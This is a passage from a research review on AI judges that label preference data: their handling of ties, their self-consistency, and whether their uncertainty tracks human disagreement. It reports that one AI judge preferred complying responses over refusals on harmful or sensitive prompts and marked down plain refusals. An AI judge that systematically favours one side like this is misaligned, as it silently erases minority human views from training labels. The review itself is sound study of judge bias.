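Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on the score ranges of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their model predicts an average and a spread for each response, which together determine how the difference between two responses varies from rater to rater. A difference of less than 0.5 points counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. When two responses have the same average, the spread shows whether raters are indifferent or have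 opposing preferences. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of raters significantly preferring each response and the rest slightly preferring one or the other.

On MultiPref, this model reached an AUROC of 0.615 and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the best AUROC was 0.648, from a related model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5. The earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.549 on MultiPref and predicted raters' choices much less accurately. As tested, it ignored ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. These results suggest that the grades developers usually throw away contain useful information about disagreement,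 although an AUROC of 0.65 is still far too low to detect disagreement reliably.

### An AI judge on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pairs to an AI judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbot responses. The judge could declare a tie, and the table shows how often it named a winner instead.

| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
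|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It named one much less often when people called a tie, so its decisiveness on diverging pairs was not just a habit of always choosing. HelpSteer2 gives weaker support, because the judge named a winner on 57.3% of diverging pairs, closer to its rate on ties than to its rate on agreed pairs. It matched its rate on agreed pairs only when people diverged strongly.

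The researchers argue that an ideal evaluator would label diverging pairs as ties. This makes sense for a benchmark that ranks models, because no model should lose points for being on one side of a legitimate disagreement. It makes less sense for preference data, because a tie label would record opposition as indifference. A single human rater would also name a winner on most of these pairs. A judge loses the minority's view only if it keeps naming the same winner or consistently favours one kind of response. How often it names a winner in a single vote doesn't show whether it does either.

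On harmful or sensitive prompts from MultiPref where human raters disagreed about which response was better, the AI judge preferred a response that complied over one that refused in 68% of cases, preferred the refusal in 18%, and called a tie in the rest. Among these pairs, when both responses refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%. Refusals that proposed a solution won 74% and lost 22%, and those that criticized the user's request or values won 65% and lost 25%. Those that plainly stated the model could not comply won only 22% and lost 71%. The win rates alone do not show whether the judge exaggerated the human majority's view or departed from it, since that depends on how the human votes divided.

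The judge also favored one type of response when prompts were unclear. Some models answer an ambiguous request by covering several interpretations, while others ask the user what they meant. On a collection of underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

Zhang and colleagues then used their disagreement-predicting reward model to find the prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of the top 50, one model complied and another refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five. In one of the most divisive prompts, the user asked for a description of a person in a linked photo. A refusal that explained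 the privacy concern and suggested alternatives scored 7, while a two-sentence refusal scored 3. These numbers are small, and the researchers deliberately selected extreme cases. But the judge's consistent preference for compliance is much stronger evidence of lost opinion than a high rate of picking winners, because training labels from such a judge would leave out the views of people who preferred the refusal.

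### One AI-judged dataset, step by step

Repeated votes on the same pair can show whether a judge keeps choosing the same winner. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 32 votes per pair for two datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of summaries. They built the datasets to compare what a fixed budget buys in human-judged and AI-judged data.

Everything in the datasets came from language models. An 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, received a randomly chosen persona and wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post in character. The same model then wrote two candidate responses or summaries, which differed only because the researchers sampled the model twice. Filters for length, repetition and formatting removed about half of the raw text.

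A second model, Qwen-3-32B, acted as the judge. For conversations, the researchers instructed it to choose the more helpful and honest response, explain why, and answer "A" or "B". They repeated this 32 times for each pair, shuffling the order of the responses to offset position bias, and labeled the response with more votes as chosen. In one published example, a user asks why a film crew might not use every type of lighting in every scene. The chosen response is a single sentence about unwanted shadows and reflections. The rejected response is longer and discusses mood and the director's vision, but ends with a stray, nonsensical clause.

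The judge's self-consistency was 91.9% on conversations and 88.1% on summaries, so on average about 29 of the 32 votes on a conversation agreed. A judge that tossed a coin for every vote would score about 57%, since random votes rarely split exactly in half, and 32 people drawn from a population divided 60/40 would score about 61%. The judge thus behaved like a population with very few dissenters on most pairs. That alone doesn't show that it hid human disagreement, because people might have agreed on these pairs too.

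Banerjee and colleagues report human agreement, but for a different judge and different pairs. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task to check gpt-oss-20b, the model that evaluated their trained systems. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summaries, so it agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. The 60% agreement on summaries suggests that people can easily disagree about this kind of text, though the figure is very uncertain with only two raters and 50 comparisons.

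The researchers discarded a pair only when the votes split exactly 16 to 16. This happened for 754 of 105,882 conversation pairs and 809 of 110,448 summary pairs, or about 0.7% of each. It would be wrong to conclude that the judge found only 0.7% of pairs equally good. It had no way to call a tie, and an exact split is unlikely even for a completely indifferent judge:

$$\binom{32}{16}\frac{1}{2^{32}} \approx 0.14$$

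If the judge had chosen at random every time, this rule would still have kept 86% of the pairs and given each one a winner. The 754 exact splits could have come from up to about 5,400 pairs judged at random, or 5% of the total. Position bias could also have produced some of the splits. A person who presses a "tie" button, by contrast, states directly that neither response is better, and that judgment doesn't depend on how many other people vote.

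Pairs that split 17 to 15 stayed in the data with the same label as pairs that split 32 to 0. The researchers had already paid for all 32 votes, at about one cent per conversation pair and two cents per summary pair, so they could have stored the vote share as a soft label at no extra cost.

### Ties depend on the question asked

A fairer comparison of ties has people and an AI judge rate the same pairs of answers, with a tie option for both. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, using 5,103 pairs from Search Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two AI search systems and vote. Users called 20.5% of the pairs a tie and said that both answers were bad in another 11.4%. The AI judge, GPT-4.1, called only 4.25% a tie.

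When users had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with them about two times in three, so it was not choosing at random. But going by the published counts, it also named a winner in roughly nine out of ten comparisons that users had called even, including those voted "both bad".

Part of the gap between 32% and 4% probably comes from differences in how users and the judge compared answers. Users, unlike the judge, had a separate button for two bad answers. The judge's instructions suggested a tie when both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, which is a much stricter test than most users would apply. Each user was also judging answers to their own question and may have been satisfied with either.

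*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that the judging format can change the tie rate by a factor of 15. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal on 59.8% of pairs. When it saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it called a tie on 3.9%.

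Rounding explains much of this. GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so responses of similar quality often got the same one. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores supplied with the data favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect a difference in most of the pairs it had originally tied. This gives developers who want to find the better response good reason to prefer direct comparison, but it will also produce a winner when the difference hardly matters to anyone.

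Human tie rates also vary with the models being compared. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026), who was not part of the RLAIF team, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. Across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% for closely matched models, and one model pair in ten had a rate of about 23% or higher.

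| Pairs | Who judged | Format | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, median model pair (Lee) | People | Direct comparison | 11.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, closely matched models (Lee) | People | Direct comparison | 21.1% |
| Search Arena (Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues) | People | Direct comparison | 20.5%, plus 11.4% "both bad" |
| The same Search Arena pairs | GPT-4.1 | Direct comparison | 4.25% |
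| 7,000 pairs (Landesberg) | GPT-5 | Separate scores | 59.8% |
| The same 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | Direct comparison | 3.9% |

The direct comparisons suggest that AI judges call fewer ties than people do, but only the Search Arena figures cover AI and human judgments of the same responses. The figure for GPT-5 with separate scores shows that an AI-judged dataset can also have far more ties than a human one. It is therefore hard to tell from a tie rate whether a judge is more decisive than people without knowing the format used.

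Ties in the scores can disappear when developers prepare the data for training. *TODO* (short for "tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization"; Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a popular version of UltraFeedback that reduces GPT-4's grades to a winner and a loser. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses say she was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both have a score of 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred.

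Standard DPO has no use for the information that two responses are equal, so it trains the model towards the listed winner even though nobody judged it better. Guo and colleagues change the formula so that a response wins only if its score is ahead by more than a margin, α:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that A or B wins. With α at 0.5, the value they used, two responses with equal scores have a 24% chance of a tie and a 38% chance each of winning. When a pair is labelled a tie, training pulls the two scores closer together.

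They tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. When ties were added to make up 17% of the Chatbot Arena training data, DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The new method's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. On UltraFeedback, where the ties came from GPT-4's grades, adding 20% ties lowered accuracy for both methods. This may be because ties between coarse AI scores contain less information than ties that people chose, but a single experiment on each dataset can't establish that.

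### Models that say "hard to say" more often than people

AI judges are not always more decisive than people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent models classify the reasoning in 220 US Supreme Court opinions. For each opinion, the models answered 14 questions about legal philosophy, such as whether the reasoning leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. Each question offered two opposing positions and "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training answered the same questions.

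For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "hard to say" when the human annotator took a position, so these models must have chosen "hard to say" more often overall than the annotators did. For the other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was that the model and the annotator took opposite positions. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often on questions where the annotators disagreed.

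This task differs from preference labelling in ways that may explain the result. The models classified one text instead of comparing two, and the uncertain answer was one of three clearly described options used for every question. "Hard to say" also covers missing information, while a tie is a judgement that two responses are equally good. Even so, Zheng and colleagues show that language models do not avoid uncertain answers in every task.

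### What human datasets leave out

Human-labelled datasets also lose opinion before anyone trains on them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so it had about 10,000 pairs rather than the 12,000 they analysed after restoring the missing ones. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref had also both been released with only combined labels. A developer who used the original HelpSteer2 would have seen less disagreement than its raters had expressed. Anyone comparing it with an AI-judged dataset would have underestimated what the AI judge left out.

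Combined labels also hide who disagreed. Suppose one rater in four prefers the shorter response on many different pairs. This suggests a consistent minority taste if it is always the same person, but looks more like chance or changing circumstances if it is a different person each time. Telling these cases apart requires an anonymous code that links each rater's votes, which a majority label does not include. Researchers can still withhold names, as they have good privacy reasons to do.

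Some datasets of human preferences were built without asking anyone to state a preference. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers its labels from Reddit scores, counting a comment as preferred if it was written later than another comment on the same post but has a higher score. This reduces many people's votes to a single winner. When Banerjee and colleagues used this data, they removed more of the close cases to reduce noise, keeping only pairs where the winning comment had more than twice the other's score. Reddit scores do reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, but the rule discards close scores whether they came from noise or from divided opinion in the community.

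Researchers who evaluate models make similar choices. Lee discards ties in the main analysis, which calculates the smallest number of votes needed to tell two models apart. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model raises that number from 186 to 300 for a closely matched pair. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, so that models don't lose points for a reasonable refusal or a request for clarification. That would make the rankings fairer, but the benchmarks couldn't reveal a judge that always sides with the same group.

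One advantage of human datasets is that the original votes may still exist. Zhang and colleagues could restore the disagreement in HelpSteer2 because several people had labelled each pair and the creators had kept their answers. A developer who keeps all 32 votes on a pair in an AI-judged dataset still has only one judge's view of it.

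## Whether a judge's uncertainty tracks human disagreement

A developer who has only an AI judge could still look for signs of human disagreement in the judge's uncertainty. The judge might change its verdict when asked again, give both responses similar probabilities, or predict that people would disagree. If this happened mainly on pairs that people disagree about, soft labels from one judge could preserve part of the distribution of human preferences. The link has been weak in tests so far, partly because few people rated each item.

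### One judge asked many times

Repeated votes from one rater vary because the rater is unsure, careless or influenced by details such as the order of the responses. Votes from many people vary for the same reasons, and also because people differ from one another. Let p_i be the probability that rater i picks response A on a given occasion, and p the average of these probabilities over the population. The variance of a vote from a randomly chosen person then has two parts:

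$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within raters}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{between raters}}$$

Suppose half the population picks A 92% of the time and the other half picks B 92% of the time. Choices are split evenly overall, so the total variance is 0.25. About 0.07 of this is variation within raters (0.92 × 0.08), and the remaining 0.18 is variation between them. Asking one person a thousand times would reveal only the variation within that rater.

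An AI judge with a self-consistency of 92% on this pair, about the average for conversations in the 32-vote dataset, would resemble one member of this population. It could behave exactly like one human rater and still not show that half of all people firmly prefer the other response.

A judge's self-consistency also depends on the sampling temperature, which developers choose. If the verdict is a single word, its odds at temperature T are its odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. With no change in the split in human opinion, a judge that picks A 60% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 69% of the time at 0.5, 88% at 0.2 and, in principle, every time at 0.

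In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1, in shuffled order. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and the judges could call a tie. On average, 86.4% of a judge's votes on a pair matched its most common verdict, but this varied widely between pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three pairs in ten, while on the least stable pair one judge's most common verdict got only 44% of its votes.

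Some of this variation has little to do with the responses. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. On average, eleven votes were enough to reproduce a judge's 50-vote verdict with 95% probability, so further votes usually add little information, even about the judge's own verdict.

### Two measures of predicted disagreement

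Researchers can ask a model to predict how people will divide instead of relying on a judge's uncertainty. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to check such predictions. For a preference pair, let p be the share of people who prefer A and q the share the model predicts.

Variance correlation is the correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) across all pairs. Each quantity is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when opinion is evenly split, so a high correlation means the model tends to predict more disagreement on the pairs where people disagree more. Distributional alignment is the average absolute difference between p and q. Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower values are better.

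The two measures can rank judges differently, as an example with three pairs shows.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Variance correlation | Distributional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 90% | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| Judge on the wrong side | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident judge | 100% | 95% | 90% | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Judge that always predicts 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | undefined | 0.13 |

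The judge on the wrong side has a perfect variance correlation because the variance, p(1 − p), is the same for 90% and 10%. The judge that always predicts 70% has the lowest distance, even though it ignores the responses. A low distance is therefore impressive only if it is lower than that of a well-chosen constant prediction.

### Asking models how people would divide

Ni and colleagues used five sets of human labels, with at least four raters per item. In one set, from the Gab Hate Corpus, people marked social media posts as hate speech or not. In three, from GoEmotions, they marked posts for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. In the last, from HelpSteer2, they gave preferences between chatbot responses. From each set the researchers took 1,000 random items and a further 200 on which at least two raters, and between a third and a half of the total, disagreed with the majority.

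The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers compared an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which was trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. They obtained the predictions in two ways. They asked the model to state the percentage of people who would choose a label, and they also had it name the most likely human label ten times and calculated the percentage from its answers.

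Stated percentages tracked human disagreement clearly better than repeated sampling did. They had the higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, and the smaller distance in 92.5% of comparisons on the random items and 98.3% on the divided ones. Repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. The methods differed partly because their prompts asked different things. A model that predicts a 60/40 split should still name the same most likely label all ten times, which looks like a prediction of unanimity. An AI judge that only picks the better response has the same problem, because its prompt doesn't ask about the minority.

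Ni and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence in the majority's choice from the share of people who made that choice. If 60% of people prefer A, a model can correctly be 100% confident that the majority prefers A, but treating that confidence as a vote share would ignore the other 40%. A judge's confidence can therefore be well calibrated for the majority label without indicating how much people disagree.

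On the divided items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares than ordinary models did in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely helped. Ordinary models usually improved when they wrote out their reasoning first, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer makes it harder for a model to represent several defensible ones.

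To look for a cause, they read 40 hate-speech predictions on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 differed sharply. R1's predictions tended to rest on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3's more often took people's different backgrounds into account. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 in 87.5% of these cases.

That tendency helps on items selected because people disagreed and hurts where people agree. On the random items, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons, and the difference in variance correlation could be due to chance. The result on divided items may therefore mean that reasoning models predict agreement everywhere, not that they are worse at identifying which items divide people.

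Of the five datasets, HelpSteer2 is the closest to preference data used for training, and the results on it were weak. The table averages the percentages that the individual models gave in their responses when the prompt included no example items.

| HelpSteer2 | Variance correlation, random pairs | Distance, random pairs | Distance, divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, direct answer | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.233 |
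| Ordinary models, reasoning first | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning models | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.222 |

On HelpSteer2, the highest variance correlation was 0.230, from DeepSeek-V3 when it reasoned first, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in human disagreement. The averages on hate speech were 0.36 to 0.37. Larger models did better on HelpSteer2. Among ordinary models that reasoned first, the correlation rose from 0.127 at 8 billion parameters to 0.230 at 671 billion. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Adding five example items with their human vote shares made the distance worse in every HelpSteer2 comparison.

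On the divided pairs, always predicting 50% would have been more accurate than the best language model. The minority share on these pairs is at least a third, so that prediction would be off by at most 0.167, while the best language model's distance was 0.170. Two small models trained on human votes reached 0.094 and 0.109, but their variance correlations on random HelpSteer2 pairs were 0.003 and 0.020. They had probably learned to predict a middling share for every pair rather than to recognize the divisive ones.

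### What four raters can reveal

Four votes give only a rough picture of a preference distribution, and this limits how well any model can score. If people divide 60/40 on a pair, four randomly chosen raters will all agree with probability

$$0.6^4 + 0.4^4 = 0.155$$

so the pair looks unanimous 15.5% of the time. Four raters also split on 34% of 90/10 pairs, as in the earlier example. A model that correctly expects much more disagreement on a 60/40 pair than on a 90/10 pair will therefore often appear to be wrong.

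If half the pairs in a dataset split people 60/40 and the other half 90/10, a model that predicted every split exactly would have a variance correlation of only 0.54 with the votes of four raters per pair, and 0.89 with the votes of 25. If HelpSteer2 had this mix and four raters per pair, DeepSeek-V3's 0.230 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.43 with disagreement in the whole population. The real mix is unknown, so 0.43 is only an illustration, but 0.230 almost certainly understates how well the model predicts human disagreement.

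Even perfect predictions don't bring the distances to zero. The observed share among four raters differs from the true share by 0.21 on average for a 60/40 pair and by 0.13 for a 90/10 pair. The distances of about 0.25 on random HelpSteer2 pairs are therefore not far above those of perfect predictions on closely divided pairs.

Ni and colleagues required at least two dissenters for an item to count as divided, which removes much of this noise. In the same imaginary dataset, 88% of the pairs on which four raters split two to two would be 60/40 pairs. The limit also applies to the earlier tests of reward models on MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and it may have kept the models' scores closer to chance.

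### The spread of a judge's own scores

Most AI judges in training pipelines only pick the better response or score each one, without predicting how people would judge. Their uncertainty could still indicate where people disagree. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this uncertainty from the probabilities a judge gives to each possible verdict or score, so they didn't need repeated votes. For each item, they compared the standard deviation of this distribution with that of the human judgements.

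On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the spread of GPT-4o's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of human judgments, depending on the format. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.14 to 0.24 when it scored the responses, but there was no correlation when it chose between them directly.

They also used 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated on five attributes.

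| Rank correlation between judge spread and human spread | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The near-zero result for verbosity matters for preference data because length and level of detail were the most common causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2. The judges had rated all five attributes in one pass, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether committing to the earlier scores had made the later ones less uncertain. It had not, since the average spread was similar for every attribute. On HelpSteer2's pairwise preferences, both judges had severe position bias, and their spread did not correlate with human disagreement.

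Even a weakly informative spread can be better than a single score. For the helpfulness ratings, the researchers measured how far probability would have to move along the 0-to-1 rating scale to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. For GPT-4o, the distance was 0.188 with the full distribution and 0.218 with only the most likely score. On MT-Bench preferences, using the full distribution brought little or no improvement.

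Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the spread of the AI judge's judgments in every setting tested. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench responses, the standard deviation of its judgments averaged 0.114 if it answered directly and 0.012 if it first wrote an explanation. If the spread were the same on every pair, the losing response would have had a probability of about 1.3% with direct answers and about 0.014% with explanations. By comparison, when a population is divided 60/40, the standard deviation of a vote is 0.49.

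Once the judge has written an explanation that favours A, it is almost certain to choose A. A different explanation might have led to B, but the researchers generated only the most likely explanation for each judgement, so their measure leaves out this variation. Sampling many explanations might restore some of the spread, though it would still be variation within one judge.

Reasoning first helped the ordinary models in the study by Ni and colleagues, but those models were reasoning about how a group would vote and could conclude that it would split 60/40. A judge explaining its own preference normally concludes that one response is better, so the two results need not conflict. Developers who want both an explanation and an estimate of disagreement therefore have reason to request them separately.

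### Average ratings from 25 people

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more ratings per item. They used 50 open-ended prompts from their Infinity-Chat dataset, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

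Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from four AI judges, six reward models and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on the probability they assigned to each response. The correlations were substantially lower for responses on which raters disagreed most and for those they rated as similar in quality. The researchers conclude that models are less well calibrated to human ratings in these cases.

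The result concerns average ratings, so it doesn't test whether a judge is less certain when people disagree. Even the claim about averages needs care, because selecting the most disputed items also narrows the range of the averages. For example, ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3. On pairs, the researchers' measure of disagreement is highest when votes for the two responses are evenly split, which usually puts the average preference near zero.

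A narrower range of average ratings lowers their correlation with the judge's scores, even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose the population's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across all responses, and the judge's scores equal these averages plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.71. Among disputed responses whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it drops to 0.37, although the judge's errors are the same size. The drop is steeper if each population average is estimated from 25 ratings, because the estimates vary by chance. If individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1.25, the correlations become 0.63 and 0.23.

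Jiang and colleagues chose average ratings because they were concerned that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so that training favours one of them without justification. Correlation is a poor test of this, however, because a judge could give nearly identical scores to equally liked responses, as they want, and still have a correlation near zero with the human averages if the small remaining differences were random. The size of the score gaps is a more direct measure, and on other data reward models did keep sizeable gaps on diverging pairs.

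Because the dataset has 25 ratings per item, researchers could make a fairer comparison by testing how well the average rating of 12 people predicts the average of the other 13, first on all items and then on the disputed ones. If the correlation between the two groups fell as much as the judges' correlation did, the judges would have no special difficulty with disputed items. Researchers could also use the 25 ratings to check whether a judge's predicted distribution matches the human one, with much less noise than four raters allow.

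### Panels of different judges

If one judge cannot show variation between raters, one alternative is to ask several different models. Their votes vary, but that variation represents human disagreement only if the models differ in the ways people do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They classified pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each item came with labels from 100 people. A judge made an error, by Kohli's definition, when it departed from the majority label. The effective number of independent votes on a panel of k judges is

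$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different developers, so choosing different brands did not solve the problem. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation and left the panel with 1.94 effective votes.

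People's departures from the majority label are also correlated, because more people depart from it on closely divided items. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine judges. Closely divided items do not account for the whole deficit, since the panel of judges was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

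These figures measure how much a panel helps to find the majority label. The rank correlation between the panel's disagreement and human disagreement, which was 0.30, is more relevant to whether the panel reproduces a split. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the panel's vote shares and the human ones was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Some increase is unavoidable with nine votes, because nine randomly chosen people would miss an even two-way split by 0.14 on average and an even three-way split by 0.18. The panel's distance on the most disputed items was about twice that.

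Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known winner, and found 1.99 effective votes. This extends the finding to preference labels, but only to mistakes the judges share on such pairs. It does not show how the judges would divide on pairs that people disagree about.

*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) appears to show the opposite. Nine judges scored 120 items against rubrics, three times each, and hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.042. Yet each judge was consistent enough with itself that a classifier could identify the judge from its rubric scores alone 77.1% of the time.

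Alpha and error correlation measure different things. Suppose one judge scores three responses 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient judge scores them 4, 5 and 6. They rank the responses identically and would produce the same preference labels, but alpha for numerical scores is exactly 0. Nasser lists both harshness and the weight given to different criteria among the stable differences between the judges, but only differences in weighting would change which response wins. The low alpha therefore does not establish that the judges had opposing preferences. It also compares the judges only with one another, so their disagreement need not resemble disagreement among people.

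*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that five AI judges and three human raters gave to 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers used correlations between individual raters' scores, so constant differences in leniency did not affect the results.

| Average correlation between two raters | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
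|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, which the paper counts as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But a judge agreed with a person only 58% and 66% as much as two people agreed with each other. On task quality, where raters could check specific requirements, that proportion was 88%. Anyone who saw only how much the judges agreed with each other could easily have assumed they also agreed with people.

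A fair comparison requires judges and people to predict the same target. Comparing judges with an average human rating would have hidden part of the gap, because an average of three people's ratings contains less noise than one person's rating and is easier to predict. Against that average, the judges' correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people.

The gap was larger in a second dataset, which covered health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Judges and people chose the better answer in each of 2,430 pairs, and Cohen's kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining more judges brings the scores closer to the judges' shared view, not to the human ratings. A larger panel of similar models can therefore give steadier labels without recovering opinions that all its members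 miss.

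## Whose opinions AI judges follow

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, an AI judge's choice matches only some of their opinions. To tell whether the judge consistently agrees with the same people, researchers need to know who the raters were. MultiPref records whether each rater was an ordinary crowd worker or an expert screened by the dataset's creators. Two raters of each kind judged every pair of responses.

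### Experts and crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers' labels with experts' labels. Two raters often disagreed, and the two experts on a pair did so half the time, so the main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs (of 10,461) on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd and expert labels differed on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2% of the pairs, the two groups chose opposite winners, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

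Jha treats these figures as the effect of whom a developer hires, but chance could produce reversals of this size. Take the earlier imaginary dataset in which half the pairs divide people 60/40 and the other half 90/10, and suppose experts and crowd workers have exactly the same tastes. Among the pairs on which two random experts agree and two random crowd workers agree, the pools would name opposite winners on

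$$\frac{2(0.6^2)(0.4^2) + 2(0.9^2)(0.1^2)}{(0.6^2+0.4^2)^2 + (0.9^2+0.1^2)^2} \approx 14\%$$

The 9.2% therefore doesn't establish that experts want something different. Randomly splitting each pair's four raters into two teams, and counting how often the teams have opposite preferences, would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

The AI judges' verdicts are better evidence, because a judge should agree equally often with two pools drawn from one population. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 pairs in both presentation orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the other pool. The table's two agreement columns and first gap cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

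| Judge | Verdict reverses when the order is swapped | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Gap (points) | Gap on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The last column shows the measure Jha committed to in advance, and two of its three confidence intervals reach zero. The first attempt to replicate the result on a second model, with half the sample, failed, with a gap of 3.2 points and an interval from −1.2 to 7.3. The effect became clear only after Jha doubled the sample.

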